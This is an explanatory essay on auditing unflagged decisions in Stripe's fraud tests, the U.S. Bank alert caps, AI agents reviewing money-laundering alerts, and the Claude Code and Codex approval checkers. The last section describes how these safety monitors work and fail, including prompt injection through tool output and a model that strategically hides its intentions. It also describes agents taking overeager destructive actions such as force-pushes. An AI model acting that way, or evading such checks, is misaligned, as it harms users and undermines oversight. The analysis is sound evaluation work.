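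The weighted test lets through 400 frauds costing $40,000 and 600 good payments worth $30,000, so it costs $10,000 more than blocking everything. The uniform 1% test lets through 600 frauds and only 400 good payments, for a net cost of $40,000. It would also include only about 400 payments from just above the threshold, too few to be confident that the fraud rate there is below one in three. The weighted test includes 800, which is just enough, but it estimates the total number of wrongful blocks slightly less precisely.

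Someone has to pay for the fraud that the company deliberately lets through. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for this. Under Stripe's general terms, sellers are responsible for accepted payments that turn out to be fraudulent, so a payment company could run the test while sellers bear the losses. Cardholders may also have to notice and dispute charges that the company would otherwise have blocked.

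The test measures mistakes without correcting most of them. In the weighted example, 600 of the 40,000 legitimate payments go through and the other 39,400 are still blocked. The company knows roughly how many legitimate payments are blocked, but not which ones.

### When the estimate can mislead

The calculation assumes that payments are independent, but thieves often try the same card several times. If every attempt has a one-in-50 chance of getting through, a thief who tries ten times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Manapat therefore recommends making one random choice per checkout session.

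A very small chance of letting a payment through can also make the error rates unstable. If the company lets through only one in 10,000 payments with the highest score, each payment it lets through gets a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first calculated its error rates over a rolling 90-day period, they jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the period.

Counting too early can make the blocks look much worse than they are. In the uniform example, suppose cardholders have disputed only half of the 600 frauds when the company counts the results. The other 300 still look legitimate, so the company would estimate 70,000 wrongful blocks instead of 40,000. Waiting two months mostly solves this, but by then the estimate describes an older pattern of fraud.

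Some frauds never lead to a dispute. Stripe notes that card issuers may resolve fraud internally without reporting it to the card network, so treating every undisputed payment as legitimate would overstate the number of wrongful blocks. The issuer may also decline a payment that Stripe lets through, and Stripe then doesn't learn how that payment would have turned out. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about Stripe's fraud system, Senthil Nathan lists choosing a definition of fraud that works for all sellers as one of the system's three main machine learning problems.

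### Testing at Stripe today

Stripe still experiments on live payments. It changes the reported risk score for what it calls "a small subset of payments" to measure its models and collect data for new ones. This presumably lets through some payments that Radar would have blocked. Stripe's example records have no field that marks an altered score, so a seller could mistake one for the model's real assessment. Storing the original score with the altered one, as Manapat's log stores both decisions, would prevent this.

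Stripe shows sellers on the Plus and Pro plans an estimated false positive rate for their block rules. It calculates the rate from experiments across its network, using the risk scores of the payments that each rule blocks. This means a small shop doesn't have to run its own test, but the estimate could be wrong for one with unusual customers. For example, travelers buying train tickets abroad may look suspicious on most websites but be typical customers of a railway.

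Such a shop could run a similar test on rules it has written itself. Stripe lets sellers apply a rule to only a percentage of matching payments, and retries that it recognizes as the same transaction get the same result. Applying a block rule to 99% of matching payments would let about 1% past that rule, though another rule or the card issuer could still stop them. At 0%, Radar only reports what the rule would have done. This lets the seller see how all the matching payments turn out before blocking any, but it also means accepting all the fraud that the rule would have stopped.

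Stripe also suggests adding a random number to a block rule so that a small share of payments is not blocked. It advises against using a separate allow rule for this, because an allow rule overrides every block and makes the original rule's performance harder to track.

### Europe's fraud-rate limits

In the European Union, a payment company's freedom to skip the identity check depends partly on its fraud rate. The current payment services directive, known as PSD2, normally requires strong authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. For online card payments, this usually means 3D Secure. One exemption lets a company rely on its own risk analysis instead. *PSD2 and EU Open Banking* gives the limits as 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.01%, with a maximum payment of €500. For remote card payments, the steps are as follows:

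| Largest exempt payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud per €1 million of payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €1,300 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €600 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €100 |

The company must record its fraud rates and have its calculations audited. The card issuer still makes the final decision and can insist on authentication. The seller generally remains liable for fraud on payments exempt from the check.

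Companies can therefore skip checks on larger payments only while their fraud rates stay low enough. But the fraud rate covers only payments that went through, so it doesn't count wrongful blocks. Suppose a company processes €1 billion in card payments, of which €800,000, or 0.08%, is fraudulent. It then blocks another €2 million of payments, including €250,000 of fraud. Its fraud rate falls to 0.055%, which qualifies it for the €250 limit. A regulator that looked only at the fraud rate would see this improvement but not the €1.75 million of legitimate payments the company refused.

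The rule could discourage companies from finding out how many blocks are wrong. If the 400 frauds in the weighted test averaged €100 each, they would add €40,000 to the company's fraud total. On €1 billion of payments, this would raise the fraud rate by 0.004 percentage points, or two-fifths of the strictest limit. A regulator could avoid this by counting fraud from approved tests separately.

The EU is about to replace these rules with the Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the regulation on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and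 PSR final compromise texts published*), which would be in late 2028 if the EU publishes it in January 2027.

Zammit and Savona report that the agreed text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including the one for risk analysis. The fraud-rate limits could still change. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect new technical standards on fraud statistics and exemption criteria 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

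The regulation will also make some missed frauds more expensive for banks. They will have to refund customers tricked by criminals posing as their bank, if certain conditions are met. A failure to monitor transactions can also affect who bears the loss. Banks will therefore probably lower their blocking thresholds and refuse more genuine payments, which the fraud rate does not count.

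## Bank money-laundering alerts: the U.S. Bank case

A bank can't rely on customers to report laundered money as they report card fraud, because the people at both ends of the transfer want it to go through. To find what its monitoring software has missed, the bank has to investigate transactions that raised no alert. U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, ran such tests for about five years. It kept finding suspicious activity, and it stopped the tests in April 2012.

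### From transaction to report

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to watch for money laundering and to file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is disguising where it came from or who owns it, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, and the law forbids it from telling the customer about the report.

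According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as true in 2018, U.S. Bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace to pick out transactions for investigators to review. Its Security Blanket tool scored transactions every month for how unusual they were for the customer. A set of rules called Queries searched for particular signs of suspicious activity. Anything beyond a tool's threshold was supposed to raise an alert. An investigator then looked into the customer's activity and either closed the alert or filed a report.

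Transactions below the alert threshold fall in the accept band, and those that trigger alerts fall in the review band. There is no discard band, because the software examines transactions that have already happened and only selects which ones a person should review. To test the threshold, a bank only has to pay an investigator to review transactions below it, whereas a payment company has to let some suspicious payments through to learn how they turn out.

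An alert can still end in a false negative. In April 2011, SearchSpace flagged an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender later convicted of racketeering, fraud and money laundering. An analyst sent the branch a list of questions, but a branch employee was reluctant to contact such a valuable client. With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without getting an answer or filing a report. The bank first reported Tucker in November 2013, after prosecutors subpoenaed it.

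### Alerts fitted to the staff

On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month rather than one for every transaction above a certain score. The score needed to trigger an alert could therefore change without anyone resetting it. Suppose investigators receive the 500 highest-scoring transactions each month, and in a quiet month the lowest of these scores 70. If suspicious activity then doubles, the lowest might score 85, and a transfer scoring 80 would no longer trigger an alert, though it would have a month earlier.

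The bank lowered the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. In memos, it usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for the Queries, which were better at finding suspicious activity. But it had only 22 Queries and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in its own documents that staffing increasingly determined the limits, and it called this a risk. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32 investigators according to the Statement of Facts and 30 according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

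The bank used an unwritten "triage" process to choose which alerts to investigate from several Queries about wire transfers. In June 2013 these Queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. Most of the silent decisions here therefore came after the software raised an alert, when nobody opened it.

Another rule suppressed repeat alerts for 90 days. Once a Query had flagged an account, no Query could flag it again in that period, however suspicious the new activity was and whether or not the first alert had led to a report. A customer flagged over a small matter on March 1 could therefore move any amount of money until the end of May without triggering another Query alert. A 2013 review of just three Queries estimated that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

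Under the earlier cost formulas, each cap implied a high cost per review. If half of the items just below the threshold deserve a report, a bank that doesn't review them is acting as if a review costs at least half as much as a missed report.

In 2010 some employees tried to change this by proposing that the bank review customers about whom it had received subpoenas and other legal demands, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. The anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was not practical until the bank had staff to do the work. A new officer, who arrived in July 2012, ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced that number with fixed score thresholds, which it chose to produce about 500 alerts a month and never adjusted for risk. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The caps on Queries stayed in place until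 2014.

### Testing just below the threshold

From 2007 or earlier, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries. Each month it took a small sample of items that had fallen just short of an alert, had investigators examine them, and counted how many deserved a report. The threshold was probably low enough if almost none did, but a high share meant the bank should lower it.

The share was always high, though the documents give different figures for it:

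| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share that led to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memo, December 2009 | 47 items tested by October 2009 | 17 of 47, or 36% (the memo says 26%) |
| Internal message, November 2011 | Four Queries over the past year | 30% to 80% |
| FinCEN | The same year | 50% on average |
| Prosecutors' press release | The tests in general | More than 25%, and up to 80% |

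The press release is *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The memo's 26% is probably an arithmetic error, and the correct figure strengthens the case for a lower threshold. The sample is small but still informative because the rate is so high. If the 47 items were randomly selected from those just below the threshold, the true share was probably between 24% and 50%.

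The anti-money-laundering officer wrote the memo to ask the chief compliance officer for more staff. He or she projected that the bank would file 47% more reports in 2009 than in 2007, with only 15.6% more employees, and warned that a regulator could easily argue that the tests showed a need for more alerts. The request went unanswered. The officer sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

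Around April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests had caught would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who devised this explanation admitted to a colleague that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. The explanation also didn't account for how long the bank would take to reach those who did. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the staff to investigate. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the regulator could ask to see them.

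The testing worked as an audit sample. It cost little and found the fault, and the employees who ran it rightly asked for lower thresholds. But lowering them required more investigators, and the managers who could have provided them didn't. From then on, each month's test added to the written evidence that the bank knew what it was missing. Managers who don't intend to act on a test have a reason to end it, so it matters who has the power to do so. At U.S. Bank, the department that ran the tests had that power, and it also wrote the minutes explaining why the tests ended.

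### What the regulator was told

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, had repeatedly warned bank officials not to base monitoring on staff size. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents showing monthly alert targets and results from the below-threshold tests. But officials didn't disclose that the bank had set the limits according to its resources, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. An examiner could not tell from a target of 500 alerts whether the bank had based it on risk or on budget.

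The chief compliance officer told the officials who arrived in 2012 that the OCC knew about these practices and had at least tacitly accepted them. The next year, those officials drafted a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps as manipulation of the system's output. The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps before the chief executive saw it. In 2013 the former anti-money-laundering officer described the whole program to a colleague as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

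An independent check of the software could have exposed the caps, and the OCC had asked for one as early as 2008. But in 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace was still writing the validation and having a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that signing did not mean vouching for anything. The employee thought the OCC might eventually insist on outside auditors, who would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

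In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts. Some employees kept avoiding full answers for several months. The bank's new chief risk officer then brought in outside lawyers, who reported to the OCC that November.

### Looking back at old transactions

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank reanalyzed old transactions to see what it had missed. It could do this because a monitoring system, unlike a mail filter that deletes messages, leaves the transaction records in place. The analysis produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million.

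Prosecutors describe the look-back as covering the six months before the bank corrected each practice. FinCEN describes several look-backs over different periods and divides the late reports by cause:

| What had gone wrong | Late reports | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps in the monitoring software | 987 | More than $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate look-back | 541 | More than $90 million |
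| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | More than $380 million |
| Transfers through a large money transmitter | 431 | More than $12 million |

FinCEN attributes the 1,528 reports in the first two rows, nearly three-quarters of all the reports, to alert suppression. But the 162 reports about high-risk customers and cash vault services cover more than half of the money, so a bank that looked only at the number of missed reports would have misjudged where the largest sums were going. The bank maintained some of these practices for five years or more and reanalyzed only about six months of each, so it probably never reported most of what it had missed.

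The headline penalties overlap. The bank's parent agreed to pay $528 million to settle the criminal case, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC penalty. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but required only $70 million beyond the criminal settlement. The payments therefore total $598 million, although the three agencies' figures add up to $788 million. By 2018 the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 employees whose duties included investigating alerts.

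FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and employees had warned in internal memos that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". Memos from the testing helped to establish who had known about the problem, but the testing didn't protect the bank's customers or the public.

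### How much a sample can show

The below-threshold tests showed that the threshold was too high, but not how much the bank was missing overall. The 2009 sample came from items less than 10% outside the threshold, where suspicious activity is presumably most common, and FinCEN's 50% average applies only to items like these. If half of the 24,179 look-back alerts had each led to a report, the bank would have filed about 12,000. It filed 2,121, or about one for every 11 alerts. The comparison is rough because the look-backs also covered other failures and one report can deal with several alerts.

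A sample from just below the threshold can also make a bank's monitoring look better than it is. Suppose a rule flags wire transfers of $10,000 or more, and the bank samples those between $9,000 and $10,000. A launderer who knows or guesses the limit can make any number of $5,000 transfers without appearing in the sample.

Some transactions are never scored. U.S. Bank let people without an account send money through Western Union at its branches, but SearchSpace didn't monitor these transfers. In 2012 the branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions, about half of them for non-customers. This gap accounts for 431 of the late reports, and no sample of scored items could have included the non-customers' transfers. To learn everything it misses, a bank has to sample from all its transactions, not just from the monitoring system's output.

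To estimate the error rate across all silent decisions, the bank would need a random sample of them. The calculation is simple if the sample contains no errors. If a share p of the silent items are errors, the chance that one randomly chosen item is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that could reasonably have produced a clean sample:

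(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

If 300 random items contain no error, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. The audits of deleted mail described earlier used the same rule. Each error that turns up in the sample raises the limit:

| Random items checked | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
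|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | Below 1.6% | Below 2.1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.16% | Below 0.21% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.016% | Below 0.021% |

The rule assumes that the checker recognizes every error. If the checker misses half of them, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample doubles to about 6/n, and ruling out an error rate of 0.1% requires checking about 6,000 items. This matters more for money laundering than for spam because launderers try to make each transaction look ordinary, and an investigator can judge only whether it seems suspicious.

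Checking 3,000 items would have been a large job for U.S. Bank, equal to six months of its Security Blanket alerts at the 2009 limit. Even if the check had found nothing, many customers who deserved a report could have remained undetected. If one in 10,000 of a bank's million unflagged customers deserved a report, there would be 100 such customers, yet a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them about three times in four.

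A bank can therefore do better by sampling heavily near the threshold, where each review is most likely to find something, and lightly everywhere else. It then has to weight the results, as in the payment tests. The light sample won't measure a very rare problem precisely, but it can reveal a common one that the rules don't cover.

In 2014 a consultant for U.S. Bank examined 68 accounts that Queries had flagged the year before but that had fallen below the alert limits. The consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The review showed that the problem was still there about two years after the bank had stopped its own tests.

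### Rules on thresholds and testing

Regulators already expected banks to test their thresholds, document why those thresholds suited their risks, have their software independently validated, and employ enough staff. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered capping alerts based on staffing levels reckless. U.S. Bank's failures therefore didn't result from a gap in the rules.

New York addresses the problem by involving senior people. The New York Department of Financial Services adopted *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, known as Part 504, after investigations found weak oversight and accountability at the top of the institutions it regulates. Part 504 sets out what a monitoring program must have and requires the board or senior officers to confirm to the regulator every year what they have done to check that the institution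 complies. Directors who must make this statement have a reason to ask for test results. But they depend on employees to provide those results, and at U.S. Bank the chief compliance officer edited what the chief executive saw.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, was issued jointly with the OCC and a third banking agency on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. It recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, monitoring the model as conditions change, and having it challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. A colleague's signature on the software manager's own validation would clearly fall short of this.

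However, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The Security Blanket, which scored how unusual a transaction was, would probably count as a model, but some of the Queries might not. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests found the problem in the Queries, so a bank that tested only what the guidance covers could leave out that part of its system. Bank Secrecy Act duties apply to both the Security Blanket and the Queries.

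SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. It says banks should choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same guidance to national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that controls could depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster,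 this framework creates no enforceable requirements either. It does suggest monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance. A wrongly closed alert can be such an event, and a bank can use the 3/n rule to work out how many closed alerts it would have to check to find out how rare these errors are.

### AI agents as investigators

Some banks now use AI agents to investigate the alerts that monitoring software raises. First National Bank of Omaha says that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The bank's chief risk officer, Nick Baxter, says in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the software's vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, that adopting agents wasn't a major leap because the bank had used the vendor's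 products for years. With $34.6 billion in assets, the bank is just large enough to be among those to which SR 26-2 is meant to be most relevant, but the guidance doesn't cover its agents.

Agents can also take over a whole stage of the work. Bretton AI (2026), a company that sells them to banks, says its agents complete first-level alert reviews, while people lead the more complex investigations that follow. If nobody else looks at an alert that an agent closes, the closure is a silent decision and belongs in the audit sample along with the transactions that raised no alert.

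*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that Bretton also tested 14 leading AI models on 79 first-level cases. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and write an accurate record justifying the decision. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%. On average, the models reached the same decision as the human analysts in 65% of attempts, but they reached the same decision and produced an acceptable record in only 28%. So in more than half of the attempts that reached the right decision, a later reviewer could not have relied on the record to see why.

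Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. Missed escalations are the more dangerous mistake for an agent working alone, because a person will see the cases it escalates but may never see the ones it closes. The models did worst on complicated cases, passing only 13% of those with ten or more counterparties. For most models, wrong decisions came mainly from poor judgment rather than errors in the data, so better access to bank records would probably not fix most of the mistakes.

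Bretton has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models need specialized software around them. The test also treats the human analysts' decisions as correct, and Randall gives no pass rate for people held to the same standard. The test is therefore stronger evidence that agents' decisions to close alerts need checking than that people would do better.

Faster research alone would not have solved U.S. Bank's problem. Investigators who worked twice as fast in June 2013 could have reviewed about 200 of the 57,000 flagged customers instead of about 100. AI agents that completed the reviews could have covered them all, but if they had wrongly closed 1% of the cases, about 570 suspicious customers would have gone unreported. To show that the error rate was below 1%, the bank's investigators would have had to recheck at least 300 randomly chosen closures, about three times the number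 of wire-transfer cases they reviewed that month, and find no mistakes.

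## Coding agents: automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so a mistake can delete work or expose a password. The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask before each risky step. Anthropic's Claude Code used to do this by default, and OpenAI's Codex asks when it needs to leave its sandbox. But users approve nearly all of these requests. Both companies now offer a second AI model that answers them for the user, and Anthropic has made this the usual starting mode.

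### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published when the feature launched in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. The company attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts stop reading them.

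The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve about 97% of the commands if 97% of them were harmless. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they don't accept everything. Many also take steps to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered general-purpose tools such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

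OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". Asking too often can therefore leave an agent with less supervision than asking rarely, because users respond by letting more actions through automatically.

### How auto mode sorts actions

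Anthropic launched its alternative, auto mode, on March 24, 2026, as Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, noted that day. It treats actions in three ways:

- Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither does anything the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because users can review them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.
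- Everything else goes to a checking model, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The checking model works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run at once. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Operators have no numerical score to adjust. The instruction to err on the side of blocking acts as a low threshold for flagging, and the second stage acts as a review band in which the model, rather than a person, does the reviewing.

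Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete all that match a pattern. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

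The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker (a prompt injection). In Anthropic's tests, including this text also made the model miss more overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the model then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

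Because of this choice, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the checking model can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the model now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, a report on whether there is any.

When the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block, so a false positive usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, where there is no user to ask, the March version ended the run at that point. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a step that was meant to bring in a person no longer does so in these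 runs.

### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the checking model on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but can't catch any the first stage missed. Of those flagged actions, it released about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the overeager ones.

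Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false positives and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. It is therefore worth having unless a missed dangerous action does more harm than about 780 false positives. If each false positive wastes ten cents' worth of time, that threshold is $78, and deleting a production database costs far more.

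But false positives also cause approval prompts to return. With the first stage alone, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Users would then be clicking "approve" again, probably no more carefully than before. An operator could get some of both benefits by skipping the second stage only for commands that could do irreversible damage.

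The 17% is presumably nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The rise from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of only five or six actions, though the much larger test on artificial leaks also found a change in the same direction.

The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the test excluded overeager actions that nobody noticed. If the model tends to miss the same actions as people, its true miss rate is higher than the rate measured in the test.

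In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says auto mode is much better than no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully.

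Denials in real use are hard to interpret because some may be harmless actions blocked by mistake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May contained a denial, and takes this as evidence that the checks are useful. But mistaken blocks alone could produce that rate. If a typical session contained 26 harmless actions, each with a 0.4% chance of being blocked, about 10% of sessions would include a denial. Someone would have to examine the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

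### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and actions that stay within its limits need no approval. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, such as contacting a website, Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewing agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The automatic reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. In manual mode, the user would have been prompted 720 times. With Auto-review, 9,993 of the 10,000 actions ran without a person approving them individually. The proportions depend on the work and on how the operator has set up the sandbox.

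| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs unchecked? | Reading, edits inside the project, and actions the user's rules allow | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| What does the checker receive? | User messages, commands and the project's instructions | User messages, the agent's visible messages, commands and tool output |
| What happens after a denial? | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route | The same, or it stops and asks the user |
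| When do repeated denials stop it? | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

The two companies made opposite choices about tool output. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex's reviewer typically sees tool output and can run read-only checks, though it rarely runs them. It can therefore find out who owns a job before letting Codex cancel it. However, text planted by an attacker can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

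Users can override a denial only for one retry of the exact same action. The reviewer checks that retry too, and can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode caught 83%, but Anthropic's examples came from real sessions and the confidence interval for the 83% reaches 91%, so the reviewer may not be better. Auto-review also stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. The figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but the catch rate then depends heavily on who decides what counts as dangerous.

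Codex's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is good or inattentive. OpenAI would need to audit a sample of approvals to find out how many were mistaken.

OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review's reviewer could be misled. The company says the feature doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, partly because the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with logs of approval decisions and restrictions on network access for its own staff.

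### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human reviewers and its checking model, which it calls the classifier. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

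The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also says that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow from these numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
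| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain a gap this large. But the testers may not represent programmers at work well. They had no code of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than a programmer who has spent a month on a project, and some may have wanted to finish quickly. Knowing they were being evaluated, however, could have made them more careful.

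The decline during long sessions is better evidence of fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The stakes were equally artificial throughout, so they can't easily explain the decline. But even the early figure is low, so most of the misses happened before testers had seen 50 prompts.

The comparison also says nothing about harmless commands. A full comparison would count both kinds of error on the same set of commands.

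Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits when agents run for longer. Its article also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Instead of relying on the vendor's study, an employer could plant a few prompts of this kind in its own engineers' sessions, provided that approving one doesn't run anything and the engineers have agreed to such tests.

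### Flagged sessions and commissioned tests

To supplement the experiment, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database was an example of a 7. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

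The percentages come from real sessions, but they depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The same percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. To compare the risks properly, Anthropic would need the share of all sessions of each kind that were harmful, including unflagged ones.

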